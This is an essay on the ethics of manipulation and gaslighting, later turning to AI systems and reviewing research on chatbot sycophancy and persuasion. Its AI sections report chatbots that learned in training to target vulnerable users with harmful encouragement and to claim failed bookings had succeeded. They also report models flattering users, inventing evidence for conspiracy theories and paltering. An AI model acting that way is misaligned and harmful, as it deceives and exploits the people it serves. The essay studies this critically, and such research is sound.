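On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because it gets people to make mistakes, and mistakes are bad. Cohen doubts that the badness of mistakes explains what is wrong with manipulation. People often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, but not when they misread a train timetable. Mara would have made the same mistake if the clerk had mistyped the figure, but she would have had much less to resent. Noggle could say that causing a mistake on purpose is worse than making one, but then the badness of mistakes is only part of the explanation, and the rest is about how people may treat each other.

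Gibert thinks manipulation isn't wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference. She argues from cases where, she thinks, one person makes another's reasoning worse without wronging him. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters look cheap by comparison. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe until he takes foolish risks.

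Parmer answers that many people do object to such tactics. Where the tactics are acceptable, he thinks it is because competitive conventions make possible things that people value, such as an exciting game. Baron could similarly say that the usual objection doesn't apply in a game.

Another of Gibert's cases is harder for her to explain. Molly and Sue like the same man, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert agrees that this is wrong and suggests that Molly violated his right not to be misled. Parmer objects that she introduced this right just to deal with this case. She also needs a theory of rights that forbids misleading people while allowing manipulation, and he doubts she can find one.

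Even so, Gibert's approach is useful in practice. Tom's violations in Mara's case are easy to name, since he lied to her, sabotaged her work and threatened to keep money she had earned. Mike's guilt trip is a harder test. Janice has good reason to complain that he exaggerated her parents' fear to stop her going to Brazil, but a right not to have one's father exaggerate his worries seems invented to fit the case.

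The philosopher Patricia Greenspan instead connects the wrong to relationships. She argues that manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and that what counts as fair depends on who the two people are. A husband may not mind if his wife flirts with him to keep him home from a poker game, but a patient is entitled to expect that his nurse won't flirt with him to change his mind. Greenspan also notes that people often recommend manipulation to women who can't get what they want by acting openly. If Paula had flattered Gregory to get permission to leave the house, it would be odd to accuse her of treating him unfairly, since he had already made fair dealing impossible.

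These explanations can be combined. Renzo's best explains why what Tom did to Mara was wrong even if she ends up happy, and harm makes the wrong worse. Greenspan's helps explain why the same tactic can be acceptable in one relationship but not in another.

### Whether manipulation is usually bad

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen denies that there is always a moral reason against manipulation. He argues that no single feature that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This doesn't establish his conclusion by itself, because every case might still have at least one such feature, which would give a moral reason against it.

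Cohen therefore also gives examples of manipulation that isn't bad at all. When a small girl won't take off her pajamas, her parent tells her that getting dressed faster than the parent will prove she is a grown-up. People calm one another's insecurities in ways that have little to do with argument, so that they can work or talk together. Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" and thinks human life depends on it too much for it to be inherently bad. In his view, it seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples.

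This conclusion depends on how much counts as manipulation. In the opening chapter of his book, Cohen describes an ordinary morning full of manipulation, such as choosing clothes to impress colleagues and greeting a grouchy landlord with a big smile. Later in the chapter, he argues against a rival definition on the grounds that people don't normally call it manipulation to smile at a clerk or dress well for an interview. He allows that such behavior can be manipulative under some descriptions. But the more of it he counts as manipulation, the easier it is to show that manipulation is mostly harmless.

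Someone who defines manipulation more narrowly could agree with Cohen's judgment of every smile and still think there is always a reason not to manipulate. The disagreement hardly matters for judging Tom, because forging a letter and moving invoices would be wrong on either view.

### What is distinctively wrong with gaslighting

Gaslighting usually involves lies and emotional pressure, but many philosophers think it is also wrong in a way of its own. One explanation draws on Miranda Fricker's idea, from her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, that people can be wronged "as knowers". Her main example is a listener whose prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. The students who explained away each of a woman's reports of discrimination may have wronged her in this way.

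Gregory's case is different because he doesn't underestimate Paula. He knows she is right about the gaslights, but he makes her underestimate herself and gets their housemaid, Nancy, to underestimate her too.

Abramson thinks gaslighting is wrong because it destroys the target's standing to disagree, and she doesn't think the Kantian idea of using people captures this. In the film *Gaslight*, Gregory uses Paula to get at the jewels, but he also attacks her mind, which a burglar wouldn't have needed to do to take them.

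Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, agrees that the story isn't about a robbery, though she defends a broader Kantian idea of respect. She thinks it is misleading to treat gaslighting as a wrong to someone as a knower. On her account, the gaslighter seeks to dominate his target by making her lose self-respect. By self-respect, Bagnoli mainly means a person's awareness that she is entitled to make claims on others as their equal.

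Self-respect in this sense is different from self-trust. A patient with early Alzheimer's disease may have good reason to doubt her memory, but she can still insist that her doctors listen to her. Gregory wants Paula to stop insisting on being heard. He shows her evidence and she tries to answer it, which looks like an ordinary attempt to settle a disagreement. But he uses the evidence to convince her that she needs his protection, and because she is reasonable, she goes along with it.

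Other people help him, sometimes without knowing it. Nancy believes Paula is mad and treats her with hostility, which Paula takes as further proof that she is inadequate. He also keeps Paula away from everyone else who might have contradicted him. Bagnoli considers this isolation part of the wrong as well as a means to it, because it estranges Paula from the community in which she could make claims.

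Bagnoli's explanation fits Tom, who wanted Mara to ask him what to do, but not Mara's worried aunt, who didn't want to dominate anybody when she told Mara that she had become forgetful. Someone who thinks the aunt gaslit Mara by accident needs a different explanation of why it was wrong, perhaps that the aunt gave Mara's own account too little credit.

### Comparison with a threat

Because Tom's threat is open, Mara can resent him, tell a friend, see a lawyer or refuse to give in. Bagnoli notes that the victim of a threat can judge for herself whether to submit. She may decide that giving in is sensible and still be just as sure of her right to object.

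Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Imagining disclosure also shows how Tom's methods differ. The threat would work just as well if he explained what he was doing. The forged letter would stop working if he admitted forging it, and Mara would be at least as angry as she was about the threat, so the lie only postponed her objection. But if, after a summer of gaslighting her, he confessed to moving the invoices, she might think he was making it up to spare her feelings.

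Gaslighting is worse than a threat in that it damages the ability its victim would need in order to protest. Other people often learn of a wrong from the victim's complaint, so gaslighting can also go on for longer.

A threat can still be worse than a hidden distortion. Threatening to kill someone's child is far worse than forging a failure rate. Bagnoli also recognises that coercion can be humiliating, and that some coercers force their victims to choose between options that are all morally forbidden. She thinks even these victims may keep their self-respect as moral agents, but that is little comfort to them. Open manipulation, such as Mike's guilt trip, also leaves its target able to object.

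### Consent

If manipulated people still choose autonomously, as Buss argues, why should their consent ever be invalid? Suppose Mara signs a five-year contract with the firm because she believes most students like her fail. If the clerk mistyped the figure and Tom knew nothing about it, the contract probably binds her, though a kind brother would release her from it. If Tom forged the letter, he can't fairly hold her to the contract. Her beliefs and reasoning are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what Tom did. Plausibly, people can't gain a claim on someone by seriously wronging her.

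The word "seriously" is needed because some wrongs, such as a threat to break a window, are too slight to cancel consent. This could explain why people disagree about DeGrazia and Millum's cancer patient, who agreed to chemotherapy because he liked the young doctor his physicians had sent in. Someone who thinks the doctors only used a little charm will accept his consent, but someone who thinks they exploited his loneliness may not.

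The principle also covers consent someone gives after gaslighting, even if nobody lied about what she was agreeing to. Bagnoli discusses the 2013 film *Philomena*, in which a young Catholic woman becomes pregnant and has to live in a convent. The nuns treat her as a sinner with defective judgment, and she comes to believe that she is unfit to be a mother. Penniless and ashamed, she gives up her son for adoption and later deeply regrets it. Bagnoli says the nuns used the idea of sin to extort her consent.

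Philomena may have had mixed feelings about the adoption at the time, as Bagnoli acknowledges, and she might have agreed to it in a kinder place. But the nuns weren't entitled to rely on her agreement after teaching her that her own objections were worth nothing. Tom isn't entitled to rely on the signature Mara gave after being gaslit, for the same reason. It would be harder to say what should happen if an outside company had signed the contract in good faith, because the company, like the adoptive parents in such a case, may have done nothing wrong.

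### Blame

Renzo uses imaginary cases to separate who is responsible from who should bear the harm. In one, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb in a crowd. She reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint. In a second version, an optical illusion produces the evidence. In a third, Al is mistaken and persuades her in good faith.

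Bianca reasons equally well in each case, so Renzo accepts Buss's point that she is equally responsible for what she does. But he thinks the cases differ in who is liable to defensive harm, meaning whom others may harm to protect Clint without wronging that person. When Al has manipulated Bianca, he can be liable ahead of her, and may even be liable instead of her. Renzo can therefore hold that manipulation matters morally without claiming that Bianca lost control of her actions.

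A similar approach makes sense for smaller losses. Mara's friend loses the deposit on their shared flat because Mara believed the forged letter. Tom should pay it back, whether or not anyone also blames Mara for breaking her promise. If the clerk had made an honest mistake, Mara and her friend would have a much weaker claim against the clerk.

The aunt partly resembles Bianca, since Tom misled her too. But Renzo stipulates that Bianca's belief was reasonable, while the aunt repeated a serious claim about Mara's mind without seeing any evidence for it herself. She deserves some blame for that, though much less than Tom. Bagnoli likewise holds bystanders partly responsible when their hostility or indifference helps a gaslighter succeed.

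Victims sometimes forgive people whom others would blame. In the film, Philomena forgives the nuns, and a journalist helping her find her son disapproves. Bagnoli suggests the journalist may suspect that the forgiveness reflects the nuns' judgment more than Philomena's. He could be right, but he can blame the nuns without settling that. If he tells Philomena that she can't really mean it, he gives her another reason to distrust her judgment.

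## Can a system without intentions manipulate or gaslight?

The company behind a video app wants people to watch for longer. Its software writes hundreds of notifications, sends each one to a few thousand users and keeps whichever leads to the most viewing time. The winning message tells users that all their friends are watching something without them. This is usually false, but it makes people anxious enough to open the app and stay. Nobody at the company has chosen or read that message.

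If an employee had written the message to make users anxious, it would be ordinary trickery, much like Tom's forged letter, but the software had no such intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm of this kind and summarizes several views on whether it manipulates people.

### Four answers about the app

One answer is that manipulation needs no intention or other state of mind, so the app manipulates its users. This definition needs some other way to exclude accidental influence. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a person who accidentally triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

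The opposite answer is that manipulation requires intention, so the app isn't manipulating its users. This gets Daniel's case right, but it means a company could stop a message from being manipulative simply by letting software choose it, even though users would be just as anxious and misinformed.

A compromise is to say that the app manipulates only in a looser sense. Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". The Stanford Encyclopedia also counts Pepp and colleagues' 2022 paper "Manipulative Machines" as taking this position, but in their own plain-language summary, they say they are optimistic about repairing the definition that doesn't require intention.

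Human cases also cast doubt on the idea that manipulation requires intention. In Kate Manne's example, Joan's extravagant gifts make her relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously mean them to. Manne thinks people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend *not* to. Marcia Baron requires slightly more. She thinks a manipulator must aim to get the other person to do something and be reckless about how. Small children can also seem manipulative long before they could plan to distort anyone's reasoning.

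Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can deny that Joan manipulates anybody. A better reply is that Joan wants attention, whether or not she admits it to herself, while the app's software may want nothing. Her case shows that manipulation doesn't need a *conscious* intention, but it doesn't show that something without a mind can manipulate.

The last answer relies on carelessness. Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's lack of concern for whether the method reveals reasons, and argues that leading people astray is often only a side effect of getting them to act. That describes the app well, because its software compares minutes watched and would have kept a true message if it had held people longer.

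Carelessness has to mean more than an absence of care, because a thunderstorm that keeps Mara indoors also has no concern for her reasons. The app differs from the storm because it selects messages by their effect on people, so someone could have made it check whether the messages were true. This suggests judging the designers rather than the app, by whether they took enough care to prevent manipulative results.

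Whether a system without intentions can manipulate or gaslight hardly matters for explaining why a user stayed up until two in the morning. A false message made her anxious, and she can correct it. How careful the designers were seems the best guide to blame, because it doesn't depend on whether software has a mind.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four features that researchers might look for in a system.

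A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so would raise its score in training. For example, if an app is scored on minutes watched, and a user watches more when a notification makes her anxious, the app has an incentive to make her anxious, though it may never discover how. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative dialogue in the novels and web pages it learned from.

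Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. Without the intent requirement, a harmful message that the software sent once, at random, while testing would count as manipulation, which seems too strict. But there is no agreed way to measure intent. Under one definition they report, which Hal Ashton drew from criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

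By that definition, the app might intend longer viewing once it has enough data to predict which message will produce it. It doesn't intend anxiety, because it neither observes nor predicts it. So even a fairly generous definition of machine intent may exclude the effect that makes the influence objectionable.

*Covertness* is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. The app's users can see the notification but don't know that it beat hundreds of others at holding people's attention. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Open guilt trips are a problem for this view, as they are for other tests that require hidden influence. Another problem is a user who resents the app's trick but opens the app anyway.

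*Harm* raises the same difficulty as Nozick's baseline for threats. To say that the app made a user worse off, we have to know how she would have fared without it. She might have used a rival app, a feed in date order or no app at all, and her tastes would have changed somewhat anyway. Change alone doesn't show harm, because a program that teaches mathematics has to change what students believe to be of any use.

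### How training can reward changing people

Software that learns from clicks, viewing time or approval generally goes through the same cycle:

1. The system shows someone a video, a message or a reply.
2. It records how she reacts.
3. Training makes whatever got a good reaction more likely next time.
4. Her reaction depends on what she saw and also on her mood, beliefs and habits.
5. The system can therefore score better by serving her existing wants or by changing her into someone who reacts better.

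The score doesn't distinguish between these two routes. Suppose a user enjoys cooking videos and watches them for 30 minutes a day. Angry political clips would hold her for only 25 minutes a day at first, but after a week they would make her so worried about missing something that she watched for 50. Software that maximises today's viewing would show her cooking videos, but software that maximises viewing over thirty days would show her political clips, because they produce 1,325 minutes instead of 900. By the end she wants to watch political clips, and the company can truthfully say it is showing her what she wants.

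The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Carroll and colleagues worry about systems that plan over long periods. The researchers note that platforms were considering long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait. Companies have also had to push angry and sensational posts down their feeds by hand. We would expect this if their software had learned to favor such posts, though the habits of users and publishers could explain some of it.

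As a partial remedy, they discuss asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. The second question resembles asking Mara whether she would keep her payroll job if she knew how she came to want it. Like the question to Mara, it can fail if the influence has also changed the standards the person uses to answer.

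### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

Chatbots learn from approval too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when that approval comes from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the process.

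Some simulated users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. Other users were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks when talking to them, and many more of them went ahead.

In another setting, users asked a chatbot to make a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The weather might be a good reason to stay at home,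 but training reinforced the remark because it avoided a failed booking, which made it a lever in Claudia Mills's sense even though nobody intended it as one.

The most worrying result was that the chatbot learned to target vulnerable users. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed almost nothing wrong. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

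Williams and colleagues also let the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning usually included arguments that harmful advice was good for the user, and often that deceiving her was acceptable because it was for her benefit. In a person, that would be strong evidence of intent. But what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at its reply, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

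All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The researchers also considered one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are.

### What researchers and companies have found since

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it trained on, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy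 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Nobody seems to have intended the flattery, which OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. Whether the company took enough care is a separate question. It had discussed the risk of flattery, but its release process did not test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because users who tried it liked it, and later called that decision wrong. Users' approval was poor evidence that the model was working properly, because part of the problem was that it won approval through flattery.

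Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes flattery worse. Developers usually collect comparisons between replies, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and use its predictions as scores. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a chatbot starts by endorsing a user's false belief in 40% of its replies, and an endorsement scores one point more than a correction. In an idealised version of the training, the share of endorsements becomes

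0.4*e*^β / (0.4*e*^β + 0.6)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. At β = 1 the share is 64%, and at β = 2 it is 83%. If the chatbot had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time to begin with, the share at β = 1 would be just 2.7%. Training therefore adds most flattery where the model was already wavering. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in score were common and shifted the model's behavior in every set-up they tried.

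But people may not prefer flattery as much as this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human ratings. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral or personal claims, raters in one collection favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while raters in another slightly favored the less agreeable one.

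Information about the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect is much milder than that of the targeting in the 2024 experiment, but it is in the same direction and shows that information about a user can change whether a chatbot corrects her.

### A chatbot that says the user is confused

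Suppose a chatbot gives Mara advice about overtime pay on Monday. On Tuesday she asks a follow-up question, and it replies that they have never discussed overtime and that she must be confused. It repeats this each time she objects.

This could meet most of Kirk-Giannini's conditions for gaslighting. Someone who had imagined a whole conversation would have good reason to distrust her memory. If Mara uses the chatbot every day and it is usually right, she may also give its answers a lot of weight.

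The other conditions are harder to apply. Kirk-Giannini requires the influencer to communicate the claim intentionally. Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can do that, whether it believes anything, and whether its replies are testimony, which on some views means giving one's word and answering for it. The definition also requires that the influencer lack a well-justified true belief in what he says. If chatbots have no beliefs, they all meet this condition, even when what they say is true. A chatbot that correctly reminded a patient with Alzheimer's disease of a conversation with it that she had forgotten would then meet one of the conditions for gaslighting her. It makes more sense to ask whether the reply had good grounds, such as a saved record of the conversation.

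On Abramson's account, the chatbot isn't gaslighting Mara, because there is no reason to think it needs her to stop disagreeing. Bagnoli's account, on which a gaslighter seeks to dominate his target, gives the same result. On McDonald's account, the chatbot isn't gaslighting her either, unless it can misrepresent something on purpose.

Mara could still lose trust in her memory, for much the same reason as when Tom moved her invoices. But if her app has saved Monday's conversation, she is better placed than she was with Tom. She should read it herself rather than ask the chatbot whether it is sure. That would be like asking Tom, and the chatbot might change its answer just because she pressed it.

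### A chatbot that agrees with everything

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that, in earlier studies, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions after a user objected. They then used multiple-choice questions to test five families of models at successive stages of training. Even "base" models, which had only learned to predict text, leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and they leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable person. The tendency to abandon an answer when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative mostly appeared only after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

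When the objection named another answer, most of the trained assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Someone weighing the evidence would be harder to sway the surer she was. Yao and colleagues therefore describe this as compliance, not a response to new evidence.

A flattering chatbot harms judgment differently from one that tells users they are confused. Suppose Mara is 60% sure that a supplier is cheating the firm. She has a friend who would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. If the friend agrees, Mara should become 80% sure. A chatbot that agrees 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats its agreement like her friend's, she will go to 80% anyway.

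In the earlier sums, gaslighting makes Mara give her own view too little weight. Flattery can make her give it too much, and she may then dismiss the friend who disagrees. Flattery is also harder to notice, because it doesn't cause an unpleasant clash that she has to explain.

*Position* (2026) discusses reports of people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. When some of them said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation or encouraging them to check. Relatives who read the conversations said the person had come to treat the chatbot's supportive remarks as part of the evidence that the delusion was true.

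Mara can test for flattery by starting a new conversation, with any stored profile turned off, and presenting her suspicion as a view she rejects. If the chatbot now agrees that the supplier is honest, its answers were following her opinion. Giving a patient both the survival rate and the mortality rate is a similar test of whether the wording had swayed him.

Flattery can also reinforce gaslighting. If Mara told a chatbot in August, after months of misplaced invoices, that she had become too muddled to choose a career, an agreeable reply would call her wise to recognise it and confirm what Tom had taught her to believe. Training on human ratings doesn't necessarily produce that reply. In the one collection where Bhattacharjee and colleagues had enough examples of people making unsupported claims about themselves, raters favored the less agreeable answer by nearly 8 percentage points.

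## Measuring how AI systems change beliefs and wants

Nobody can check what Mara would have wanted if Tom had left her invoices alone. Researchers who study chatbots can get closer to this kind of answer by randomly assigning several thousand people to talk with a chatbot that either argues for a position or discusses a neutral subject. If the two groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

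Honest argument and trickery can both move opinions by ten points, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show which one caused it. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether the chatbot's claims were true. Most experiments measure beliefs or opinions. Fewer record what people do, and even fewer record what they say they want.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published three large experiments with several universities in the journal *Science*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that 76,977 UK adults took part. They rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking with one of 19 language models. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the models argued for 707 positions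 and used eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values.

Telling models to emphasise facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Training also mattered more than model size. Rewarding a small model for persuasive replies made it at least as persuasive as much larger ones.

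This sounds like rational persuasion, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI warns that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better than true ones. Models that need more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. Someone who used reasons as justifiers, in Claudia Mills's sense, would stop at that point, but the models kept making claims. The experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether a particular participant changed her mind because of a good argument or an invented statistic.

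### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading. A person or an AI model tried to persuade a participant of one of ten positions on UK policy, in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political subject.

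| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. It made no statistically clear difference to how persuasive they were.

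The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from any special insight into people.

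The average number of claims in each group's conversations accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The share of false claims participants heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

Whether persuading people with more claims counts as rational persuasion depends on why the extra claims work. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases people are responding to reasons, though some of the reasons are false. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Volume could then persuade them even when the case is weak, because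 a fast writer can produce a long list for almost any position. Researchers could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts to one good argument. If the longer version changed people's beliefs more than the argument alone, they would be responding to length.

Concealment probably doesn't explain AI's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make the message less persuasive. In a stricter test of hidden influence, researchers would also tell people that someone had instructed the AI to change their minds.

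### From opinions to actions

People can change their opinions without changing what they do, and the reverse also happens. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI talked with 14,779 UK adults for about seven minutes each. The AI tried to get each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

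The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), citing a later AISI review, reports that the share of participants who signed rose from about 21% to about 40%.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Other strategies included helping people plan how they would act, asking them to imagine regretting not acting, and describing them as the kind of person who supports such causes. An AI that could combine all of these raised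 signing the most, by 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. Much of the extra signing therefore probably came from people who already wanted nuclear disarmament and were prompted to act on it, just as Mara might finally post an application because a friend reminded her.

Some of these strategies look more manipulative than others. Helping someone plan how to do what she already wants to do doesn't interfere with her reasoning, but telling a lukewarm stranger that she is obviously a committed campaigner gives her a false picture of herself to live up to. Yet all eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which kind of influence produced them.

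The study of expert persuaders also measured donations. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. But when participants were given another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either conversation. The AI had changed one decision, apparently without making people more generous towards the charity in general.

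Changes in opinion were slightly more durable. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

An experiment on distortion needs a chatbot that argues for false claims. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side assigned at random. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

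With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior.

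This design comes closer to identifying manipulation because it measures the accuracy of the models' claims as well as the change in belief. The researchers allowed the models to lie, and when the ordinary GPT-4o argued for a theory, 23% of its checked claims were false. Participants' impressions would not have revealed this, because they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them and considered the two models about equally unbiased.

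People who trusted AI more at the start moved further in whichever direction the model pushed. This fits the advice experiments, in which people gave more weight to advisers who seemed better.

Afterwards, the researchers told participants when a model had misled them, and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had been 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

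As with Mara's forged letter, exposing the lie undid its effect. But belief fell below its starting point, so the correction must have done more than undo the lie. The second conversation also gave people reasons to reject the theory, and they had just learned that a chatbot had deceived them. So their final answers don't show exactly what they would have believed if nobody had interfered. The correction came within minutes, before anyone had time to make plans or lose friends over the false belief.

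### Misleading people with true facts

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. Part of the reason was that in about 15% of the conversations where they told it to promote a theory, the model failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory.

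The share of false claims in favor of the theories fell to 5.9%, but some people still came to believe the theories more. The model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, which is known as paltering. Gorin's medical researcher did the same with his terminally ill patients. Checking claims one by one would catch Tom's forged letter but not paltering, so a fact-checker would also have to consider what the listener was likely to conclude.

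Newer models differed widely in how readily they misled people when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

This last experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After a model argued for it, that proportion rose by 9 points at most, although private belief had often risen a great deal. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Someone who looked only at the posts would have missed much of the distortion in belief.

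### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

A chatbot can use manipulative tactics that fail, and it can change minds without using any. Google DeepMind researchers therefore measured tactics and results separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who made choices about public policies, investments or food supplements. Chance placed each person in one of three groups:

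- People in one group talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro after the researchers had given it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics.
- Another group's model had a hidden goal too, but instructions not to deceive people or invent information.
- The remaining participants read cards that favored one side.

In the policy conversations, a second AI model searched the replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of the replies from the model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

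Yet on policy, the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often. In the other areas, the manipulative version did better on some measures, such as getting people to switch to the supplement it favored. Overall, influence didn't reliably increase with manipulation.

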